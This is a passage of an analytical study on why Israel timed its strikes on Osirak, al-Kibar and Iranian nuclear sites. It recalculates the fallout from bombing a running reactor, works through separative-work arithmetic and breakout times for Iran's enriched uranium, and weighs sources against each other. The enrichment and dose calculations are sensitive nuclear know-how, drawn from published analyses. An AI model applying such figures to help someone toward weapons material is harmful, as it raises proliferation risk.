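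The Israeli cabinet chose a Sunday for the strike because it assumed that the 100 to 150 foreign experts at the site would be off work. It announced afterward, wrongly, that none had been hurt. The United Nations expert study *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations* (1983) counted a French technician among the three deaths that Iraq reported.

Lewis thought the raid could hardly have come at a worse time for American diplomacy, and he did not defend it. But he understood that US intelligence agreed with Israel that the reactor was essentially ready to run once Iraq received and installed some additional fuel. He therefore wrote that Begin's claim of a "very narrow window" was credible if one accepted that an Iraqi weapons capability within one to three years would be an unacceptable risk to Israel.

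This judgment supports the claim about the start date more than the claim about fallout. Lewis mentioned fallout only as an argument that Sharon and the army chief, Rafael Eitan, must have been pressing on Begin. The judgment also implies that the exact date depended on France, since the additional fuel had yet to arrive.

Lewis thought American neglect might have contributed too. In December 1980 he had asked for permission to brief Begin every two or three months on the effort to change French policy. Washington never followed up, and neither side raised the subject again before the raid. In the worked example, this silence would lower s, Begin's estimate of the chance that the program would end without a strike.

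### What bombing a running Osirak would have done to Baghdad

Members of Congress asked the Congressional Research Service whether a raid on the running reactor would have exposed Baghdad to radiation. Warren Donnelly, a specialist there, replied in a note that the U.S. Senate printed with its hearings. To maximize the contamination in his scenario, he assumed that a bomb would hit the core from directly above and vaporize it, the heat would lift the vapor high into the air, and the wind would carry it over the city.

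Donnelly estimated that the core would hold about 2.4 kg of fission products, the radioactive remains of split uranium atoms, just before a fuel change. He assumed that half of this would rise into the cloud and that half of the cloud would fall evenly on Baghdad. That would put 600 grams on a circle 10 km across (78 million square meters), or 7.7 micrograms per square meter.

Donnelly converted this to a radiation dose by treating a gram of fission products as if it were a gram of radium, which he called "a substantial simplification". A microgram of radium produces about one microroentgen an hour at a distance of one meter. The roentgen is an old unit of exposure to gamma rays. Eight micrograms therefore give about 8 microroentgens an hour, roughly the natural background. At that rate, a person would need more than 60 million hours to receive 500 roentgens, a dose that kills half of the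 people who receive it. Donnelly concluded that lethal exposures in Baghdad were most unlikely.

The radium step is wrong by a factor of thousands. Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years, so a gram of it decays slowly, while many fission products decay within hours or days. Iodine-131 alone is enough to show the error. In the Arms Control Association's *Should Israel Close Dimona?* (2008), Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, reports that the Chernobyl accident released 5.1 million curies of iodine-131 on its first day, 8% of what the core held, which implies a total of about 64 million curies. Scaled down from Chernobyl's 3,200 megawatts of heat to Osirak's 40, that is 800,000 curies of iodine-131, or more than 300 for each gram of Donnelly's fission products, compared with one curie for a gram of radium.

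A standard approximation for the heat that fission products give off after a reactor stops allows a fuller check:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's power while running, t is the time since it stopped and T is the time it had run, both in seconds. At 40 megawatts a reactor splits about 42 grams of uranium a day, so it needs about 57 days to make 2.4 kg of fission products. One day after it stops, the formula gives 0.38% of full power, or about 150 kilowatts. Roughly half of that is gamma radiation, or about 31 watts per gram of fission products. Radium together with its decay products emits about 0.01 watts of gamma radiation per gram. Per gram, the fission products emit about 3,000 times as much gamma radiation as radium after one day, and about 4,000 times as much on average between the first hour and the end of the first day.

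Donnelly also counted radiation from only one square meter of ground. A person standing in a contaminated city receives gamma rays from the ground in every direction, out to a hundred meters or more, which makes the exposure about 25 times as high. The table shows his calculation with both corrections and his other assumptions unchanged.

| Quantity | Donnelly | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Fission products on the ground | 7.7 micrograms per square meter | The same |
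| Gamma strength compared with radium | 1 | About 4,000 (first-day average) |
| Allowance for surrounding ground | None | About 25 times |
| Average exposure on the first day | 8 microroentgens an hour | About 0.8 roentgens an hour |
| Total over the first day | 0.0002 roentgens | About 20 roentgens |
| Total over the first month | 0.006 roentgens | About 150 roentgens |

The corrected exposure is about 100,000 times Donnelly's, though the approximations behind it could be off by a factor of two. The totals assume that a person stays outdoors the whole time, and buildings would block much of the radiation. Even at this higher exposure, nobody in the city would receive 500 roentgens from the ground within days or weeks, so Donnelly's conclusion about lethal doses still holds, but by a far smaller margin. However, 20 roentgens in a day is nearly twice the dose at which the UN experts said authorities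 commonly consider evacuation, so in this scenario Iraq would have had to consider evacuating much of Baghdad.

The scenario is very unlikely. Donnelly pointed out that a conventional bomb could hardly supply enough heat to vaporize the core's 744 metal fuel plates or lift the vapor high enough to travel. He expected pieces of fuel to land inside the building and perhaps up to several hundred feet outside it, endangering workers and anyone who picked them up. Dr. Selden, a weapons expert at the hearings, agreed that blowing up a running reactor would contaminate its immediate area.

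The damage from the raid gives some idea of what would have happened to a loaded core. According to the UN experts, one bomb opened a hole in the reactor building and another went through the hole and exploded inside. A large part of the containment and the upper floor fell into the water-filled reactor tank, and the building flooded. The experts found no clear evidence that this would have cut off cooling and melted a running core.

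The UN experts also estimated the harm if the core had melted. They included exposure from breathing the cloud as well as from standing on contaminated ground, and they estimated greater harm than Donnelly had. Osirak's fission products might have escaped close to the ground instead of rising in a hot plume. In still air, which is common in the region at night, people within several kilometers of the reactor might have received lethal doses.

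The experts could not rule out a total dose of 10,000 to 100,000 person-grays (the average dose multiplied by the number of people exposed) in Baghdad, 25 km away. At their rate of one death per 50 person-grays, this would cause 200 to 2,000 deaths, mostly from cancers appearing decades later. It would take an extreme release and a wind toward the city, and the wind usually blows the other way. The experts noted that Israel's official assessment had assumed a 70-megawatt reactor, while Osirak's power was 40 megawatts. They still called its estimate of the consequences unlikely but "not unrealistic".

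Begin exaggerated when he spoke of lethal fallout over Baghdad and tens of thousands of victims. The worst case was a large number of later cancers in the city and possibly early deaths near the site. A government could reasonably refuse to risk that, and what Begin and his ministers believed matters more for explaining the date of the strike than what bombing a fueled reactor would actually have done. CSIS cites a State Department memo in which Israeli officials gave the same reason, a "desire to avoid the radiation problem". This evidence doesn't establish whether fear of fallout influenced the cabinet's decision or was mainly its best public argument.

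The danger would also have built up gradually. By the formula above, a reactor that had run at full power for a single day would, a day after an attack, emit about a quarter as much radiation as one that had run for 57 days. Operators usually bring a new reactor up to full power in stages, so Israel would probably have had some days or weeks after the start-up in which a raid carried a much smaller risk. But timing a raid within that period would have required very good intelligence, and Israel could be sure of a low risk only until the start-up.

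Tuwaitha already had radioactive material in June 1981. An older Soviet-built reactor had operated there since 1967, and the building that Israel bombed held 38 irradiated fuel elements in the pool of a small test reactor next to Osirak. The fuel elements survived intact, but the UN experts thought that damage to them could have caused local contamination, so Israel accepted a small radiological risk.

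### Attacks on and near running reactors

Begin also predicted that no Israeli government would bomb a hot reactor. Later wars offer a partial test.

In 1991 the United States and its allies bombed the two remaining reactors at Tuwaitha. The larger was a Soviet-built 5-megawatt reactor, with an eighth of Osirak's power. A British defense minister, Archie Hamilton, told Parliament that significant contamination outside the immediate area was "very unlikely" because of the nature of the reactors and the local terrain (Hansard 1991). Ramberg adds that Iraq had removed the radioactive material before the strike. The raid is therefore a poor test of what happens when bombs hit a full core. The removal also shows that a fallout deadline can be reversed, because a government that expects an attack may empty its reactor to protect its own people.

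Iraq fired Scud missiles toward Israel's Dimona reactor in the same war. The reactor was running and produced plutonium for weapons, but the prospect of fallout did not stop Iraq. Ramberg used a US Defense Department computer model to estimate the effects of a successful hit, scaling the release from the first day at Chernobyl.

Estimates of Dimona's power range from 26 to 150 megawatts. Ramberg estimated that an attack in February, with winds blowing toward the West Bank, would have caused more than 600 additional cancers at 70 megawatts and more than 1,000 at 150. An August attack at 26 megawatts would have sent a narrower plume over thinly populated southern Jordan. Most people exposed would have received no more radiation on the first day than they do in a year from natural and medical sources, but doses close to the reactor would have been much higher. The cancer figures are of the same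 order of magnitude as the UN experts' range for an attack on a running Osirak, although the two studies used different methods.

Israel came closest to Begin's hypothetical choice at Bushehr, Iran's only nuclear power plant. Its reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, far more than Osirak's. On 19 June 2025 an Israeli military spokesman mistakenly announced that Israel had hit the plant. CSIS reports that before the correction calmed the region, Oman circulated advice on nuclear emergencies and Bahrain prepared 33 shelters.

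The next day, Rafael Grossi warned in *IAEA Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran* (2025) that cutting the plant's two power lines could melt the core even without a direct hit. In the worst case, people as far as several hundred kilometers away might need to evacuate, shelter or take iodine tablets. He added that an attack on the much smaller research reactor in Tehran could endanger large areas of the city.

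In the 2026 war, munitions landed much closer to Bushehr:

- **March:** A projectile destroyed a structure 350 meters from the running reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. Grossi, quoted by NucNet, called an accident at an operating plant "the reddest line of all" in nuclear safety.
- **April:** The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* counts a strike on 4 April as the fourth incident in recent weeks. A fragment killed a member of the plant's staff. Tanna (2026), in *IAEA confirms impact of recent strikes near Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant*, reported an impact only 75 meters from the site's perimeter and no damage to the plant.
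- **July:** An Iranian provincial official blamed the United States for an attack on the perimeter, in Xinhua's *Perimeter of Iran's Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant hit by U.S. projectile* (2026). Grossi said the next day that the IAEA had not observed or confirmed a direct attack on the plant, according to Xinhua's *IAEA chief says any attacks on nuclear power plants unacceptable* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster later rejected a report that US strikes had damaged it, in Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026).

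Iran kept using the Bushehr plant. Akbaba (2026), in *İran'da Buşehr Nükleer Santrali'nin birinci ünitesi yeniden faaliyetine başladı*, reported on 28 November that it was supplying electricity again after its annual maintenance and refueling.

None of these accounts establishes what the attackers were aiming at. The pattern would fit attackers who avoid the reactor but accept some risk of hitting it by mistake. Yet there are other reasons to spare Bushehr. Russia supplies its fuel and takes back the spent fuel, and CSIS rates its value to a weapons program as low. About 480 Russian employees were still there in March 2026, so a direct hit might have killed Russians as well as spreading fallout.

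A proper test would need a running reactor that Israel believed was making plutonium for a hostile state's bombs. Israel has not faced one, partly because it bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria before they started. The nearest examples are from 1991, when the American-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha and Iraq fired at Dimona.

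## Discovery of a hidden site as the trigger at al-Kibar in 2007

Syria built its reactor at al-Kibar in secret, so Israel had to discover it, unlike Osirak, which France had sold to Iraq openly. Israel bombed the al-Kibar reactor on 6 September 2007, six months after obtaining photographs of the inside and about six years after construction began.

In cases like this, a nuclear program's progress and a potential attacker's knowledge of it can advance at different rates. That knowledge can stay the same for years and then increase suddenly. A strike soon after a discovery may look like a response to a new step in the program, even if the builders have only continued as before.

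Bas and Coe's model includes both clocks, but their attacker knows from the start that a program exists. Israel learned from one set of photographs what the building was, who was helping to build it and roughly how far along it was. In the earlier worked example, an attacker that does not know of a site puts p near zero and has no target. Discovering the site raises p and can also show the attacker how soon K will rise.

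### Early suspicions, 2001 to 2006

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (April 2008) gives the American officials' account. North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians had probably begun cooperating by 1997, and construction probably started in 2001. By 2003 US analysts thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know where in Syria the work was. In 2005 they received signs of a joint project in eastern Syria's Deir ez-Zor region. Satellite pictures of the area showed a large building near the Euphrates that already looked finished. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide the building's outline, and the analysts could see no cooling system or heavy power supply that would have marked it as a reactor.

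Other accounts give a later start date. According to The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, a review of old satellite pictures put the start of construction in 2002. Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* dates the building to about 2002 and the North Korean work on the reactor inside it to 2004. On any of these dates, Syria worked for at least about three years before an outsider could prove what it was doing.

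Israeli accounts disagree about how much Israel knew in 2006. *Israeli intel on Syria reactor* (Ahronheim, 2018) summarizes an army timeline in which military intelligence concluded in January 2006 that Syria was building a reactor, and in April identified the suspicious structures near Deir ez-Zor. Amos Yadlin, who headed military intelligence at the time, remembers less certainty. In *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (Shoval and Limor, 2018), he recalled that his superiors told him to confirm or refute the suspicion, and that operations around the world by the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, then "yielded nothing". Many of his colleagues considered the search a waste of time. In August 2026 he put Israel's knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (Al Majalla, 2026).

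Yadlin's version is more believable. He would gain little by understating what his own service knew, whereas the army, which published its timeline eleven years later, had an interest in claiming that it understood early.

### The photographs and the American answer

Israel obtained proof of the reactor in early March 2007. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), which draws on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, reports that Mossad agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was out, and copied files from his computer in under an hour. The files included about three dozen color photographs from inside the building, some of which showed North Korean workers. Photographs that US officials later released show the top of a reactor vessel, with control-rod and refueling tubes arranged as in North Korea's plutonium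 reactor at Yongbyon.

Other accounts place the theft in London. The National Interest dates it to 2006, and a book that Al Majalla cites dates it to July 2007. July 2007 is too late for the first discovery, since Israel showed the photographs in Washington that spring. In 2026 Yadlin mentioned "an operation with a Syrian scientist", which fits the Vienna story.

Syria's own progress might soon have exposed the site anyway. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, said in a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) that Syria laid pipes for a massive cooling system to the Euphrates in spring 2007, and that these would have left little doubt about the site. Jeffrey Lewis, the nonproliferation scholar who founded the blog, was suspicious of an account so flattering to the CIA. Hayden's technical point is still plausible, because a reactor of this type needs a great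 deal of cooling water and its builders have to connect the supply before they start it. The chance of discovery therefore depends partly on how far construction has advanced, since the last stages are harder to hide than the earlier ones.

On 8 March the head of the Mossad, Meir Dagan, showed the findings to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, who resolved to destroy the reactor as soon as possible and wanted the United States to do it. On 18 April the Israeli defense minister told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, about the reactor, and Dagan went to Washington to brief Hayden, Vice President Dick Cheney and Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser. Elliott Abrams, then Hadley's deputy, recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that the White House visit took place in May, but Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) gives April, as Makovsky does.

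After invading Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, President George W. Bush ordered his agencies to check the Israeli claim in secret. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the photographs to those in satellite pictures. They considered whether the building might be a power plant or a water treatment works, and whether North Korea might be building the reactor for its own use. A separate CIA team assigned to challenge the finding concluded that the building was either a real reactor or a fake one.

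The CIA gave Bush four judgments:

- The building was a nuclear reactor (high confidence).
- Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters (high confidence).
- North Korea was helping to build this reactor (medium confidence).
- The reactor was part of a weapons program (low confidence).

Officials explained in 2008 that the CIA had "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program because it had little direct evidence of one. It had found neither a reprocessing plant nor work on a warhead. The officials still believed that the plutonium was for weapons, and they could think of no other use for the reactor.

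Bush discussed this with his advisers on 17 June and met Olmert two days later. By his own account, Bush told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". On 12 July he chose diplomacy. An envoy would tell Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to dismantle the reactor while the five permanent members of the UN Security Council observed. Sources differ on when Olmert learned of this decision. Makovsky writes that Bush telephoned him on the morning of 13 July, while Shoval and Limor put the news in late July and Hudson Institute's *Red Light Green Light* gives early July. Ynet also gives 13 July, but much of its account follows Makovsky's, so it adds little support.

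Accounts of Hayden's presentation agree on the four judgments and differ mainly over what he wanted Bush to do with them. The journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), reported that Hayden had shaped the presentation to discourage a strike because the intelligence was weak. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, three officials who took part in the deliberations, called Woodward's account "revisionist and misleading" in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011). Hayden wrote that he had told Bush the reactor was part of a weapons program.

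Jeffrey Lewis saw no reason for the missing plants to reassure anyone, since the CIA might not have known where they were. IAEA findings in 2026 support him in part. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the government that replaced Assad's told the agency in July about a hidden store of nuclear material. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, and confirmed that Syria had made fuel for the reactor on its own territory (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). The IAEA also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities" (Associated Press, 2026, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*).

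A plan is weaker evidence than a working plant, and nobody has shown that Syria ever separated plutonium. According to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026), IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the design was very efficient at producing weapons material but that "intentions cannot be judged". Still, the CIA lacked some of the evidence in 2007 because nobody had found it yet.

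Israel and the United States had the same photographs and expected the same start-up, so neither the discovery nor the coming fueling can explain why only Israel attacked. The two governments expected different harm. Israel regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence, which means a high L in the worked example. The Bush administration was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared a wider war with Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Gates joked that each administration was allowed one preemptive war against a Muslim country and that this one had already had its turn.

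### Barak's objection and the final vote

Olmert thought an ultimatum would let Assad stall until the reactor was running. It would also reveal that Israel had found the site. Abrams asked what would then stop Assad from moving in anti-aircraft weapons, or putting a kindergarten next to the reactor. Israel's knowledge was most useful while Syria was unaware of it, so diplomacy could have ended the opportunity to strike even before the reactor started.

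Secrecy also made Syrian retaliation less likely. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israeli army advised that he might not retaliate if Israel did not publicly claim the raid. Hiding the reactor violated his obligations to the IAEA, so he would not want to draw attention to it. The army therefore chose a small air strike over a large one or a ground attack.

Ehud Barak, who became defense minister in June, agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but wanted to give the army's northern command more time to prepare for a Syrian counterattack. He also disputed the fallout deadline, telling the security cabinet that a careful strike soon after start-up would not contaminate the Euphrates. The calculation for Osirak gives that claim some support.

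Olmert rejected the argument at length and suspected Barak of another motive. An official inquiry into Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon was due to report around the end of the year, and it might have driven Olmert from office and left Barak to order the raid. Barak told Ynet that such claims were "made up fabrications" and that he had simply wanted a slower, planned pace.

Barak's plan would have required Israel to know the day the reactor started up, which was hard to see from outside. Syria finished the pipeline and pump house in early August. US officials saw no exterior work left to do and assumed that operators could start the reactor at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Israeli officials thought they had a little more time. Yadlin recalled having about two months, and the army expected the reactor to be running toward the end of 2007.

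On 1 September one of Olmert's aides told the White House that preparations were almost complete. The security cabinet held its last meeting before the strike on 5 September and voted to attack, with one minister abstaining. It left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. The army chief recommended attacking that night, and the three agreed. Eight aircraft took off shortly before midnight and dropped their bombs just before one in the morning. Syria did not retaliate, and announced that it had driven off Israeli planes. On 10 October it blew up what remained of the reactor building.

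### How well the evidence supports each factor

The photographs made a strike in 2007 possible by giving Israel a confirmed target and a case to put to its own ministers. Apart from the disputed London stories, the accounts agree on the order of events. But an earlier discovery might not have brought an earlier raid. According to Shoval and Limor, Israeli officials decided to time the attack by the pace of construction, so with photographs in 2005 they might still have waited until 2007, as Israel had waited at Osirak. A discovery in 2008 would have changed much more, because the reactor would probably have been running.

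Israeli and American participants all describe the reactor's start-up as the deadline for a strike. "It was a race against time," Yadlin said. Olmert had set himself this deadline in March, long before he needed a public justification. At Osirak, by contrast, much of the evidence for a fallout deadline came from a government defending a raid it had just carried out. Makovsky gives no technical estimate of the danger to the Euphrates, and Israeli warnings of mass deaths, which Shoval and Limor repeat, may be as exaggerated as Begin's warnings about Baghdad. But most ministers accepted the deadline even after Barak had challenged it in front of them, and that matters more for explaining the date of the raid.

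Later inspections make it more credible that the reactor was about to start. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) quotes Grossi as saying the reactor "was almost completed". The 55 tonnes of fuel rods are roughly one load for a Yongbyon-type reactor. If Syria had already made them by September 2007, it would not have had to wait for fuel. In 2011 Jeffrey Lewis wondered whether American officials were calm because they believed Syria had no prospect of getting fuel.

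The evidence is thinnest for a press leak. According to Ynet, which cites an unnamed senior intelligence official, an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington in early September whether Israel knew of a Syrian military reactor. The Jerusalem Post's *After a decade Israel admits* reports that Fox News asked the Pentagon for information under the US Freedom of Information Act, and that Israel heard of the request. Both accounts could describe the same inquiry. Makovsky does not mention a press inquiry, despite his many interviews.

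If the story is true, the cabinet stopped deliberating on 5 September and the jets left within hours because a news report would have warned Assad. The air force had prepared to attack within 12 hours of an order. But the leak can hardly have brought the raid forward by more than a few weeks, because Israel was almost ready on 1 September and expected the reactor to start within about two months.

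### Discoveries that brought no strike

The discovery of Iran's hidden enrichment plants did not by itself trigger a strike. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visiting in February 2003 found a pilot plant and underground halls meant for some 50,000 centrifuges. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Days later the American, British and French leaders announced that the plant, Fordow, was near the city of Qom. US officials said they had known about it for several years.

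| Site | When potential attackers learned of it | Date after which a strike would be harder or more harmful | When bombers hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | 1976, from a public sale | Start-up, expected in summer 1981 | September 1980 and June 1981 |
| al-Kibar | Firmly in March 2007 | Start-up, expected in late 2007 | September 2007 |
| Natanz | By August 2002 | Burial of the halls, over the next two years or so | June 2025 |
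| Fordow | Some years before September 2009 | Completion inside a mountain | June 2025 |

Natanz was an enrichment plant, so the risk of fallout set no deadline for attacking it, and Iran did not enrich uranium there to reactor grade until 2006. The halls did become harder to destroy once Iran covered them with concrete and earth, but neither Israel nor the United States attacked before then. Bas and Coe assume that one or both seriously considered an attack in 2003, so the disclosure of the site may have prompted planning.

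The alternatives to force also looked better in Iran, which let inspectors in after the disclosure and agreed with Britain, France and Germany in late 2003 to suspend enrichment. In the worked example, this raises s, the chance that the program ends without a strike. Olmert saw no such prospect in Syria within the few months he had.

A raid on Natanz would also have achieved less, because Iran's program did not depend on a single site. Yadlin said Israel expected any uranium Syria held to lose its value once the reactor was gone, whereas Iran had workshops that could make more centrifuges. Iran's program was public by then, so its leaders could not have pretended, as Assad did, that nothing important had happened. Enrichment also had a civilian explanation, whereas the Syrian reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research.

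American intelligence agencies further weakened the case against Iran in late 2007 by publishing their judgment that Iran had halted its work on warhead design. In *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011), Hayden recalled that he and his colleagues knew this would make it harder to isolate Iran. Officials complained at the 2008 briefing that the press had misunderstood the finding, since Iran was still enriching uranium and developing missiles.

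Restraint over Fordow is harder to attribute to a lack of secrecy, because American officials knew of the site for years before Iran admitted it. But its depth made a strike more likely to fail, and by 2012 governments and newspapers were openly discussing an attack on Iran and possible retaliation. Olmert, who had sent the jets to al-Kibar within six months of seeing the photographs, sided in 2012 with the former security chiefs who opposed an Israeli attack on Iran without American support.

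## Enrichment levels and breakout time in Iran by June 2025

Israeli leaders said they attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 because it had come too close to a bomb. A recent discovery cannot explain the date, as it partly does for the strike on Syria, because the enrichment plant at Natanz had been public knowledge for almost 23 years and the one at Fordow for more than 15.

Iran did have a start-up date for one site, the heavy water reactor at Arak, now called Khondab. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran expected to commission the reactor in 2025 and begin operating it in 2026. Israel bombed it, still unfinished, on 19 June, six days into the campaign. But Iran was building it to a revised design that would make only a fraction of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and it seemed to be years from running, according to the Arms Control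 Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Israel could have waited until 2026 and still bombed the reactor before it was running.

### The work left at each level

The separative work formula gives the effort remaining from any starting point. In their *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2025), Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso assume that one bomb needs 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium. They write for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows Iran's program closely. Suppose that a plant starts with uranium at 60%, enriches it to 90% and leaves waste at 20%. It needs

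F = 25 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 43.75 kg

of feed, of which 18.75 kg ends up as waste. The separative work is

25 × 1.758 + 18.75 × 0.832 − 43.75 × 0.081 = 56 SWU,

where the three decimals are the values of V for the product, the waste and the feed. The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. Except in the first row, the waste has the enrichment level of the row above, so the plant could use it again.

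| Starting material | Waste | Feed for one bomb | Separative work | Days at Fordow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 0.3% | 5,456 kg | 4,823 SWU | 212 |
| 5% | 0.711% | 520 kg | 1,077 SWU | 47 |
| 20% | 5% | 142 kg | 235 SWU | 10 |
| 60% | 20% | 44 kg | 56 SWU | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that all 1,660 of Fordow's IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's more advanced types, work on nothing else. Albright and colleagues estimated from the plant's declared output that each provides 5 SWU a year, or about 23 SWU a day in total. Like Holdren's figures, these are ideal times.

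The work falls by a factor of four to five from one row to the next, and starting material at 10% or 40% would fall between the rows. Iran first made uranium enriched to close to 60% in April 2021, but an attacker could have bombed the same centrifuges a week later with no more fallout than before. In the worked example, reaching a higher enrichment level does not raise K, the loss that a strike brings on the attacker.

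Iran Watch's *Nuclear Strikes on Iran* puts uranium enriched to 20% at about 90% of the way to weapon grade, while the table gives 95%. For uranium enriched to 60%, Albright and colleagues give 99%, the same as the table, and Holdren gives 97%. These percentages vary by a few points depending on the assumption about waste.

Uranium enriched to less than 90% can also be used in a bomb. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, notes that the IAEA treats all uranium from 20% upward as directly usable in an explosive. A bomb of the type dropped on Nagasaki would need about twice as much uranium at 60% as at 90%, and would be heavier. He estimates that Iran's stock would have been enough for six or seven such bombs without further enrichment, or nine or ten if enriched to 90%. A gun-type bomb might take 120 kg, in which case the stock would have been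 enough for three.

FDD (2025) estimated that Iran could have made at least nine crude weapons from the same uranium at 60% and moved them by truck or shipping container. The IAEA's planning quantity gives a number close to that, but Lyman's lower estimate is more careful because it starts from a particular design. The Arms Control Association thought Iran was unlikely to build a bomb this way. Albright and colleagues nevertheless listed Iran's formal breakout time as zero. By that definition, it had reached zero long before June 2025 and could not fall further.

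### Iran's stock and how fast it grew

IAEA inspectors estimated that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 17 May 2025. That is enough for 9.3 bombs at 43.75 kg each, or 9.8 at the IAEA's own planning quantity of 41.7 kg. The second figure is probably the source of the "about 10" in an assessment by the Israeli institute INSS (2025). Liechtenstein (2025) reported in *Iran Increased Stockpile of Near Weapons-grade Uranium Before Israeli Attack* that the stock had grown to an estimated 440.9 kg by the day of Israel's attack.

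| Date | Uranium at 60% | Bombs' worth, at 43.75 kg |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 121.6 kg | 2.8 |
| February 2024 | 121.5 kg | 2.8 |
| August 2024 | 164.7 kg | 3.8 |
| October 2024 | 182.3 kg | 4.2 |
| February 2025 | 274.8 kg | 6.3 |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg | 9.3 |
| 13 June 2025 | 440.9 kg | 10.1 |

Iran's stock of 60% uranium grew slowly until late 2024 and quickly afterward. On 5 December 2024, operators at Fordow began feeding two cascades with uranium enriched to 20% instead of 5%. Fordow's monthly output of 60% uranium rose from 4.6 kg to about 32 kg, and the IAEA put it at over 34 kg by May 2025. Fordow and a pilot plant at Natanz were together adding enough for a bomb about every five weeks. The increase was significant, but it began six months before the attack.

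Iran's faster production of 60% uranium also could not last, because it used up 20% uranium much more quickly than Iran was making it. The 20% stock fell from 839 kg in October to 274.5 kg in May. At the spring's rate it would have run out in early August 2025, which agrees with the forecast Albright and colleagues made in March. Iran would then have had to make more 20% uranium or return to a slower pace. An attacker worried mainly about the growth of the 60% stock had reason to expect it to slow within two months.

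Turning the whole May stock into weapons-grade uranium would have taken about 523 SWU, or 23 days at Fordow with every IR-6 cascade running. That estimate somewhat overstates Iran's speed, because inspectors found on 28 May that operators had not begun to prepare three of the ten cascades. The seven in use had about 1,220 centrifuges and would have needed a little over three days to make enough for the first bomb and 31 days to convert the whole stock. The two cascades already making 60% uranium could have made enough for the first bomb on their own in about 12 days.

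The US Defense Intelligence Agency said in May that Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for one weapon in less than a week. On 10 June General Michael Kurilla, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, told senators that Iran could enrich enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks. Both statements appear in Just Security's *Why War?*. INSS cited professional assessments that Iran could enrich its entire stock to weapons grade in less than two weeks. That would have required centrifuges at Natanz as well as Fordow, because Fordow alone did not have the capacity.

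Once the stock exceeds 44 kg, the time to the first bomb depends only on the number and quality of the centrifuges. Iran had passed 44 kg by August 2023 at the latest, and Fordow had all ten of its IR-6 cascades by October 2024. The uranium added to the stock in the spring of 2025 would have let Iran build more bombs, but not the first one any sooner.

Estimates published before the attack also show that little of this was new. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) reported the same Washington institute's finding that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium in a month for six weapons. In March 2025 Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran could make enough for one weapon in under a week and for ten in the first month. The increase from six to ten might matter to a government that expected Iran to test one bomb and keep the rest as a deterrent, but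 it matters much less to one that regards a single Iranian bomb as intolerable.

When breakout time is short, a country may also finish enriching before others can react. Inspectors visited Natanz and Fordow regularly, and the Arms Control Association expected them to notice any move to weapons-grade uranium. But a few days' notice may be too little to organize an attack, and workers could carry the product away in small canisters. This seems the best argument for treating a level of enrichment as a deadline. The deadline would then be the date when the breakout time fell below the time the attacker needed to react. If the 12-day estimate was right, that date had already passed by September 2023 for an attacker that needed two weeks.

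### What Israel claimed

On the morning of the attack, the Israeli military said that Iran was approaching the "point of no return", according to AFP's *Israel army says had intel Iran nuclear programme nearing 'point of no return'* (2025). It cited Iran's effort to produce thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium and its dispersed and fortified enrichment plants. The statement combined two different deadlines, since the uranium concerns completing a bomb and the plants concern protecting the program from attack.

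Most of the "thousands of kilograms" was uranium enriched to low levels. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was about 9,250 kg in May, and 92% of the portion stored as gas was enriched to 5% or less. Uranium enriched to 60% made up less than a twentieth of the total.

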